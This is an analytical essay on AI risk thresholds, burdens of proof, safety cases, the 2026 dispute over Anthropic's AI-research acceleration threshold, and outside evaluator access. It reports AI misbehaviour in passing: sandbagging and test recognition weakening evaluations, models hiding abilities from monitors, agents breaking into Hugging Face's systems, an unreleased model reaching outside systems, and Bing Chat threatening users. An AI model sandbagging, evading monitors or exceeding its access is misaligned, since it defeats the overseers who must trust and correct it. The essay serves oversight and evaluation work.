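The public has the weakest role in setting thresholds, despite having the strongest claim to a say. Most of the people an engineered pandemic would kill never agreed to the risk, and many will never have used the model. But of the nine ways to justify thresholds listed in the survey, experts gave the least support to basing risk thresholds on people's preferences. They may have doubted that people can express a useful preference between a risk of one in 10,000 and one in a million. With help, people can still decide whether AI should have to be as safe as nuclear power, or whether faster medical research would justify some added risk. A regulator could put questions like these to a citizens' panel and have specialists convert the answers into numbers.

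California's law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and lets government bodies verify their claims. Companies therefore still set the thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this approach as a way to learn more before making firmer rules. That could change, since the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards on November 18.

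The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further by asking them to describe and justify how they decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, at least partly in terms of capabilities, or explain why tiers don't suit the risk and what they will use instead. Google DeepMind wrote in September 2025 that its assessments now include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". OpenAI has a governance document that covers the European and Californian duties together.

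The code gives no figure for acceptable risk. Two companies could justify limits that differ by a factor of ten, and the AI Office would have to decide whether each justification was good enough without a public standard to compare it with.

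## How much proof is required and who must supply it

A company that has set a precise threshold must still decide how sure it needs to be about which side a model is on. The hypothetical model that completed 44 of 100 hacking tasks is probably below the 50% threshold for extra safeguards, but the margin of error means it could be above it.

Whether a company must add safeguards to a model can depend on the standard of proof and the burden of proof. The standard is how strong the evidence must be before anyone acts on a claim. The burden determines which party must supply the evidence, and loses if there isn't enough. Suppose the evidence shows that a model is probably below the threshold for requiring safeguards, but with less than 95% confidence. If the standard is 95% and the company must show that the model is below the threshold, it fails and must add the safeguards. If a regulator must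 instead show that the model is above the threshold, the regulator fails and the company can release the model without them. Under a "more likely than not" standard, the company would win either way.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, write the decision rule as

take action D if and only if Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

Here Conf(D | E) is how much confidence the evidence E gives that action D is justified, and τ(D) is the threshold for that action. The threshold rises with the stakes and depends on which mistake would be worse. Organisations should set it before they see the evidence.

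The same score can be enough proof in one organisation but not in another. In an example from Srivastava and Sah, two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both find it 94% accurate. One hospital introduced it through a randomised trial and records every case in which a doctor overrules it. The other has only the accuracy figure, so it can't show that the model improved on what its doctors did before. Srivastava and Sah don't propose any thresholds for how much proof is enough, so each organisation has to set its own.

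### Setting the bar

One way to set it is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that delaying a release costs 1 unit, and that if the model is dangerous, the delay gives the company time to prevent a harm that would cost 100. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, delay is worthwhile when

100 × p > 1

or when p is more than 1%. The company therefore has to be at least 99% sure that the model is safe before it releases it.

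Before testing, specialists put the probability of danger at 5%. The company's test has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of dangerous models, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it clears 90% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, the results would be:

| | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Test flags | 40 | 95 |
| Test clears | 10 | 855 |

Of the 865 models that the test clears, 10 (about 1.2%) are dangerous. That is still above 1%, so the company should delay even after a clean result. If weak elicitation or sandbagging cuts the test's sensitivity to 40%, it clears 30 dangerous models, and the probability of danger after a clean result rises to about 3.4%.

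A flagged model has about a 30% chance of being dangerous (40 out of 135). Under a "more likely than not" standard, the company could ignore the warning, even though a delay would cause 1 unit of harm and avert an expected 30. That standard comes from civil courts, which treat a mistake in either direction as about equally bad, so it doesn't suit a decision in which one mistake is a hundred times worse than the other.

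This method is weak because small changes in the inputs can reverse the decision. If the specialists had said 4% instead of 5%, a clean test would have left about 0.9%, and the company could have released the model. Nobody could justify choosing one of those estimates over the other. If the delay had only an even chance of preventing the harm, the bar would rise to 2%, and the clean test would again be enough. Sensitivity is especially hard to estimate because testers have few known dangerous models to try a test on.

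### Why a second clean test may add little

The company could run a second test. If this test is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated to the first test's errors, it should flag eight of the ten dangerous models that the first test cleared. That leaves two dangerous models among the roughly 772 that pass both tests, or 0.3%, so the company can release its model. If the tests had 40% sensitivity, the company would need five clean results in a row to get that share below 1%.

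However, tests often share a flaw. Both may use the same inadequate prompts, or the model may recognise both as tests. Suppose the second test flags only one of the ten dangerous models, along with a tenth of the safe ones. Nine dangerous models then remain among about 779, or 1.2%, which is the same as before, so the second clean result adds nothing. The second test would have to flag at least three of the ten to bring the probability below 1%. A company that has already tried many prompts would therefore probably learn more from fine-tuning the model or examining its internal activity than from trying another set of prompts.

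### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to make similar choices with even less certain numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, which can be hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage.

Evidence arrives slowly for several reasons. Developers keep much of what they learn about their models' risks private. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. The best models also improve month by month, while major legislation usually takes years. Companies keep releasing models in the meantime, so waiting for evidence has consequences too.

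People who call for evidence-based AI policy worry most about acting too early. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several of them. Governor Gavin Newsom of California raised this concern when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before they adopt "highly committal" policies to deal with it. Others want to know the marginal risk first, meaning how much AI adds to the dangers of existing technology. These demands are reasonable because a rule against a danger that AI barely increases would sacrifice benefits for little safety.

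Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and there is no record of an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the one on which it exploded.

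They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a high standard of proof, but the parallel with AI is imperfect. By 1965, when a cancer doctor urged Congress to wait for better evidence on tobacco, the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe is much less direct.

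The two camps' positions are closer than their slogans. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is also a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

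By 2025, leading academic advocates of evidence-based policy were asking for much the same measures: testing before release, more disclosure, incident reporting and legal protection for outside researchers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also treats the gaps in the evidence as a reason for transparency, access for researchers and reporting of harm. The camps still disagree about when to restrict a model on uncertain evidence, and process rules like these can't settle that. In practice, process rules can also act as restrictions. For example, requiring a risk assessment before release delays the model until someone has finished the assessment.

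### Who should have to produce the evidence

There is a strong case for putting the burden of proof on developers. They have the models, staff and records, and they make money from a release. Putting the burden on regulators would also reward companies for not looking for dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against describing dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. Requiring evidence of safety before release gives companies a reason to investigate.

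Regulators can ask developers to support a specific safety claim at a stated level of confidence. This answers the main objection to requiring proof of safety, which is that nobody can prove a model harmless in every situation. Small developers may still struggle with the cost, which is one reason California's heavier duties apply only to companies with large revenues.

American rules for the government's own use of AI put the burden of proof on the agency using it. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, explain that a federal agency must test any "high-impact" AI in realistic conditions before using it and write an assessment of its effects. An independent reviewer inside the agency then looks for gaps. The agency can meet these requirements only if its supplier gives it access to the system and allows testing. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly signed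 a contract forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product before last-minute negotiations removed the clause.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in other safety-critical industries already write them. One for an invented hacking model might develop like this:

- The company makes a claim: releasing the model with its safeguards will not help amateurs break into business networks.
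- It gives an argument: an amateur would need hours of help, a filter blocks nearly all such requests, and monitors will notice anyone who gets past it in time to close the account.
- It attaches evidence to each part. Testers failed to get past the filter in 300 attempts, and in a trial the monitors responded within ten minutes.
- A reviewer challenges the case. All 300 attempts were in English, and a banned user could open another account and continue.

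The company then has to supply more evidence, add a safeguard or make a narrower claim. Without this structure, the company might publish the 300 failed attempts and leave readers to assume the attempts covered every language. A safety case can still be wrong, because its authors and the reviewer may miss the same danger.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure. The documentation covers how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it, and monitors it. Someone from another team looks for flaws and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk,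 and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, the company should be ready to pause all affected training.

The veto puts the burden on the team that wants to continue, and the dissenting report gives somebody the job of finding fault. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the procedure doesn't specify how confident they have to be. A case for training a model in a sealed environment doesn't justify letting staff or customers use it, so OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes different protections for research, internal use and public release.

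At the end of November, OpenAI proposed shared rules that would require every developer to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it.

### Precautions against an unconfirmed danger

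In May 2025, Anthropic could not tell whether one of its models had reached the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company's policy at the time used an earlier version of this threshold, and models that reached it needed a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, these also applied to any model that the company had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold, so uncertainty counted against releasing a model under the old protections.

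Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company applied this rule. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been far enough below the threshold not to need the stricter protections. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the weapons-related tests, and some outside red-teamers reported that its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed the stricter protections, but it could not rule this out, so it applied them. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved less, and Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold. The company could therefore still distinguish between models under the rule and did not have to treat every new one as dangerous.

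The protections included filters that block a narrow range of dangerous answers, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic expected the filters to require moderately more computing and to block some legitimate requests. It could remove the protections if later evidence showed that the model did not need them. A precaution that imposes little burden and can be reversed needs much less proof than a delay. If safeguards imposed a burden of a tenth of a unit in the invented example and averted the same harm, they would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%.

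Outsiders had less information to judge by when Anthropic ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4. In 2023 the company had promised to define that level by the time it reached ASL-3. *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the policy in force in May 2025 contained no public definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Even so, a company that says it has met a standard should be able to show that standard to the public.

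Other companies took similar precautions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. In December, Coulton (2025, *OpenAI*) reported that OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, cites preliminary evidence about Astra as one reason for strengthening the company's safeguards. Astra turned out to be over the Critical threshold, so the precaution was justified, but one case can't show how often companies add safeguards they turn out not to need.

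### Whether unjustified assumptions should stop development

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would go much further. Their argument in *Declare and Justify* (2024) runs as follows:

1. A clean evaluation is evidence of safety only if certain assumptions hold. The testers must have thought of every relevant route to harm, chosen tasks that any dangerous model would be able to do, and brought out the model's full ability.
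2. Predicting the safety of future models takes further assumptions, for example that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous ability does.
3. Developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, especially for models that might cause harm on their own initiative.
4. Regulators should therefore require developers to list and justify their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing them, and should halt development if the justifications are inadequate.

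The first three steps are convincing. Barnett and Thiergart are also right to treat misuse and autonomous action separately. Testers can compare a model's help with what human attackers need, but a model acting alone might find a route that no human tester considered, and it might not need the skills they chose to measure.

The first of the final step's two proposals, requiring developers to publish their assumptions, is a process rule that imposes little burden, and both sides of the debate on evidence-based policy could support it. The second, halting development, needs a further premise about how likely the model was to be dangerous before testing, because an unjustified assumption makes a test less informative without making the model more dangerous. In the invented example, a completely useless test would leave the probability of danger at the original 5%, and delay would be worthwhile.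 If specialists had started at 0.1%, the probability would stay there, well below the level that justifies delay. Barnett and Thiergart partly allow for this by applying their strictest demand, that the assumptions hold with very high probability, to "high-risk" systems. But regulators then need some way to decide which systems are high-risk before they have evaluations they can rely on.

The cost of a halt also depends on how long it lasts. Barnett and Thiergart write that it is unclear how anyone could justify assuming that testers have brought out a model's full ability to act autonomously. A halt that lasted until someone could justify this might have no foreseeable end. If the halt cost 50 units instead of 1, it would be worthwhile only when the probability of danger exceeded 50%. It would also achieve less if developers in other countries carried on.

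OpenAI's pause in August 2026 shows that a company can stop some work at short notice. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. It also notes that neither company was stopping altogether. OpenAI responded to an incident and to signs of a dangerous ability, whereas Barnett and Thiergart would have regulators act when a developer merely fails to justify its tests.

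Their proposal is strongest when a clean test result is the only evidence of safety and the harm would be irreversible. If a developer also has safeguards that would work even if the test had missed something, regulators could restrict the model's use while the developer gathers better evidence. But a model that can hide its abilities from testers might also evade its monitors, and then the safeguards would depend on the same unproven assumption as the test.

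## The dispute over Anthropic's AI research threshold in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether AI had already doubled the pace of AI progress. The company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, treats such a doubling as a threshold because AI that speeds up AI research could bring on other dangers much sooner. Anthropic's private estimate for mid-July was just below a twofold speedup. By mid-November, Anthropic, an outside evaluator and a researcher speaking for herself had each said whether they thought the threshold had been reached, but the public could see little of the evidence.

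### What counts as doubling

Under the policy that Anthropic put into force on July 8, the company can reach the threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best pace it has kept up without that help over at least three generations of models.
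- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, which together count as a ninefold gain. A company that had doubled its pace would make an 81-fold gain (nine times nine) in a year.

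Anthropic changed its AI research threshold between its February and August risk reports. In February it had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed about the risk in May, partly because of its own tests, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully.

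The July wording covers that possibility, since a company's pace can double while people still do much of the work. Anthropic says it looks at AI research before fields such as energy or weapons development because models are probably strongest in AI research, their effect there is easier to assess, and faster AI progress could quickly create threats in the other fields.

### The public and private versions of the August report

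Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, covering the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an unreleased internal model. It also acknowledged that its research had sped up a good deal because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

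The private version that METR read was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under a factor of two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic then added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures from that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

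At an acceleration factor of 1.97, a company makes two years of ordinary progress, less eleven days, in one year. In Anthropic's example, its models would improve 76-fold, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to detect that difference. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a fair description of the central estimate, but readers couldn't tell whether Anthropic meant 1.3 or 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

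METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". These positions are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, an article for the Future Shock newsletter, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July 15. METR and Anthropic were therefore quite close in their views of the situation in July, and disagreed more about what Anthropic should have told the public.

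### METR's estimate for October

On the same day, METR published a separate assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models by October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked on it from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

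Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may be slower.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

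acceleration = rate after October 2025 ÷ rate before

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the tasks were, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The measured acceleration also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's released models can argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. The newer unreleased models make a lasting change more likely. But when METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make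 the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

The index also doesn't match the threshold exactly. METR compared recent progress with the average pace over a period that included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. The policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest pace the company had sustained without much help from AI. If that fastest pace was a fifth higher than METR's average, an acceleration of 1.9 would count as only about 1.6.

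METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, its rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though Anthropic's staff had no consensus and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If the pace had doubled and METR's guess was right, then without AI Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. An AI contribution of that size would easily meet the policy's second condition, which requires only that a substantial contribution from AI be plausible.

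### Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave the firmest answer. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she compared METR's findings with the policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. She was speaking for herself and had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

The statements from these months are easy to confuse because they concern different periods:

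| Date in 2026 | Source | What it covers | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's public risk report | The period to July 15 | Research is faster, but not twice as fast |
| November 2 | Anthropic's amended share prospectus | The near future | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's review | Models of July 15 | They had plausibly crossed it |
| November 5 | METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) | Progress since October 2025 | Probably about twice as fast |
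| November 6 | Cotra | Progress since October 2025 | The threshold appears to be behind Anthropic |
| November 9 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | One model | It has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic's second amended prospectus | Expected models and the overall pace | The company has met the threshold |

Cotra's reading is reasonable if METR's central estimate is right, but her conclusion is firmer than the evidence available to her justified. The published interval starts at 1.5, and the comparison with all developers gives 1.4. METR had also seen evidence it couldn't publish, so she had some reason to give more weight to its overall judgement than to the index alone.

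She also worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be working. In the policy's example, if training compute still triples each year, algorithmic efficiency has to improve 27-fold instead of threefold to reach the 81-fold total. That is three years of ordinary gains in one. Cotra allows for a speedup of two to three times. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so she uses a simple model in which both matter equally:

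research output ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)

If computing for experiments doesn't grow faster, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup in output, or roughly four to nine times. As the easier ideas run out, the figure rises to perhaps ten. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra considers this surprisingly close to her estimate, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and her estimate depends on several rough assumptions. If she is broadly right, a company doesn't reach the threshold until its researchers are working about ten times as fast, so the threshold would give a rather late warning.

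Anthropic's statements of November 9 and 10 are about different questions, though they look contradictory. The first is about whether Mythos 5.2 met the threshold. The second rests on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and the policy allows this because it requires Anthropic only to observe or expect a doubling. Zinner points out that expectations matter because by the time a faster trend shows up in benchmark scores, the company has already done the research that produced it. Anthropic had acknowledged on November 2 that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

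### What the public could not check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's documents. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR was allowed to disclose that this material had been redacted, and published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

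Outsiders can therefore argue about the index, but they can't examine the evidence that persuaded METR, its reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, or its reasons for finding no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

According to METR, Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the details were confidential and could help rival developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the redacted details were commercially sensitive.

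The reason is plausible, since a measure of which techniques improved Anthropic's models fastest would be useful to a rival. The redactions also protect the company from criticism, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would help a competitor. Competitive harm is a weaker reason for withholding a single summary figure. Anthropic could have published an estimate in the form "between 1.5 and 2.3, most likely just under 2" (these numbers are hypothetical) without revealing how it trains its models.

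Anthropic's later determination is even harder to check, because its forecasts are redacted and the company has not named the future models it has in mind or said how much acceleration it expects from them.

### What followed

Anthropic announced in a document for investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that it would publish further reports.

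At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' conduct, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside participants in its bug bounty do. The policy does not require the company to stop training. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone. Under these recommendations, a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even its own most senior insiders could not use its models to cause a catastrophe.

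In November, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. On December 2, the July policy was still the current version on Anthropic's website, so the company had not rewritten the threshold after meeting it.

### Designing a threshold for estimates near the line

In 2025, Anthropic's rule for weapons-related abilities required stricter protections unless the company could show that a model was well below the threshold. The July rule for AI research takes effect only when Anthropic determines that it has reached the threshold. An estimate of 1.97 would have required action in July under the older approach, but the newer one allowed the company to wait until November. An early warning should work more like the 2025 rule, especially when the first responses are better records and security, which would be useful even after a false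 alarm.

A numerical threshold is still imprecise if the company can choose what to measure. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and the policy doesn't specify which index to use, which models to include or how much AI help counts as "significant". Anthropic could settle these questions before the next estimate. It could also publish the result as a range, so readers would know when the company was close to the threshold.

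The exact position of each threshold would matter less if there were several lower ones. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. For example, if logging began at 1.3 and tighter security at 1.6, it would matter much less whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2.03.

Revising a threshold while estimates are approaching it raises suspicion. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after the revised policy took effect, which is some evidence that the revision had not simply made the threshold too hard to meet. A company could reduce the doubt further by applying both the old and new wording to the same models in its next risk report. When a determination is based on forecasts, the company could give an outside evaluator a dated copy of the forecasts to publish once the details no longer help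 competitors, so that people could at least check later whether they were accurate.

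## What outside evaluators can see and what they can publish

A company decides what an outside evaluator sees and often has a say in what the evaluator publishes. When METR assessed Anthropic's research pace, it saw a great deal but could publish little of the evidence it found most useful. Companies gave most earlier evaluators little more than a finished model to test.

### Which claims each step of access can check

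Suppose a company claims that its new model can't guide an amateur through a break-in, that its filters stop anyone who asks for such help, and that the company monitors every copy its own staff use. An evaluator needs different access to check each claim.

The claim about the filters is the easiest to check. Anyone with an account can try to get past them, and one success disproves the claim. But a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered, and the public can't test a model that the company uses only internally.

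To check the claim about ability, evaluators need the model before its release, preferably without its safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluations have been done through an API, which lets the evaluators' software send prompts to a model on the company's servers. Some evaluators have also received versions with the safeguards removed, or a company's best internal model.

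A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators also need "white-box" access, which lets them examine the model's internals.

Documents and interviews let evaluators check a company's reasoning. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR could then judge whether the full evidence supported Anthropic's argument and tell readers about the redactions in the public version. Readers of the public version couldn't know whether the redacted passages weakened the argument.

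However, documents mostly describe what a company intends to happen. To check the claim about monitoring, evaluators need access to the live systems. They could compare the list of running agents with the list of monitored agents, or have an agent do something suspicious and see whether anyone responds.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The levels rate the audit rather than the company, so a company could get a damning report at any level.

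| Level | What auditors take on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information that the company supplies; they can speak mainly about a particular system | The best existing practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Less of what the company tells them, because they see more private information and examine the company as a whole | The recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
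| AAL-3 | Less again, though they can't yet rule out a serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Very little; they can rule out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 auditor might test a model and read the company's description of its monitors. At AAL-2, the auditor might check that description against internal records and interviews. An AAL-4 auditor would also have to establish that the company hadn't altered the records for the visit and wasn't running unmonitored agents in another data centre. Nobody can yet do this reliably, so Brundage and colleagues want companies and governments to fund research on it and try early versions.

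They also warn against judging a company by one component alone. A model can pass every test and still be vulnerable to theft, or the managers responsible for safety may never see the results. They therefore want auditors to examine computing hardware and company decision-making as well as AI systems.

### Working inside the company

An embedded assessment gives independent evaluators access like an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its own offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, describe the first two engagements of this kind in frontier AI:

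- In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents.
- In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

The evaluators at OpenAI could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They could study what the agents had done, but could not rerun the model to test a different instruction or a stricter control. They also had too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

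Charnock and colleagues consider both engagements too small, short and narrow to be a model for regular oversight. They recommend continuous assessments, in which evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work. A company that refuses a request should give the evaluators a specific reason. At a minimum, evaluators would examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what it lets them do, and whether its models behave as intended throughout their development.

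Charnock and colleagues list unannounced visits among the options, which would make it harder for a company to hide problems beforehand. A continuous team of evaluators has some of the same advantage, since a company would find it difficult to mislead them for months.

Evaluators embedded in a company's office will come across secrets unrelated to their assessment, but the company no longer has to send sensitive material to outside computers. It can supervise the evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work and restrict what they take home. However, an employee may be less frank about a safety problem when a manager is listening. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks companies to allow candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

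### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic acknowledged that month, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In October it published its own terms. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

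Anthropic gave up the right to veto what METR publishes. It can still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR can describe the redactions publicly and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

These terms are better for readers than those for METR's November assessment, when Anthropic could redact any non-public information. How much better depends on how the company interprets the categories. For example, a figure for how efficiently it trains its models might count as information about their design. METR's freedom to criticise a redaction gives Anthropic a reason to interpret the categories narrowly, since a public complaint could embarrass it more than publishing the figure would.

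OpenAI presented its own agreements, signed on November 16, as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz thinks this may be true, but points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

### How the four-company exercise worked

The largest test of these arrangements so far involved several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk that AI agents inside a company might deliberately cause harm. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, helped to structure the exercise and negotiate the agreements. A summary of the *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* divides the process into four phases:

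1. From late February to mid-March, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning. It also answered questions about the model's abilities, its own use of AI and its monitoring.
2. By early April, METR had tested the models and written a private report for each company, with its results and recommendations.
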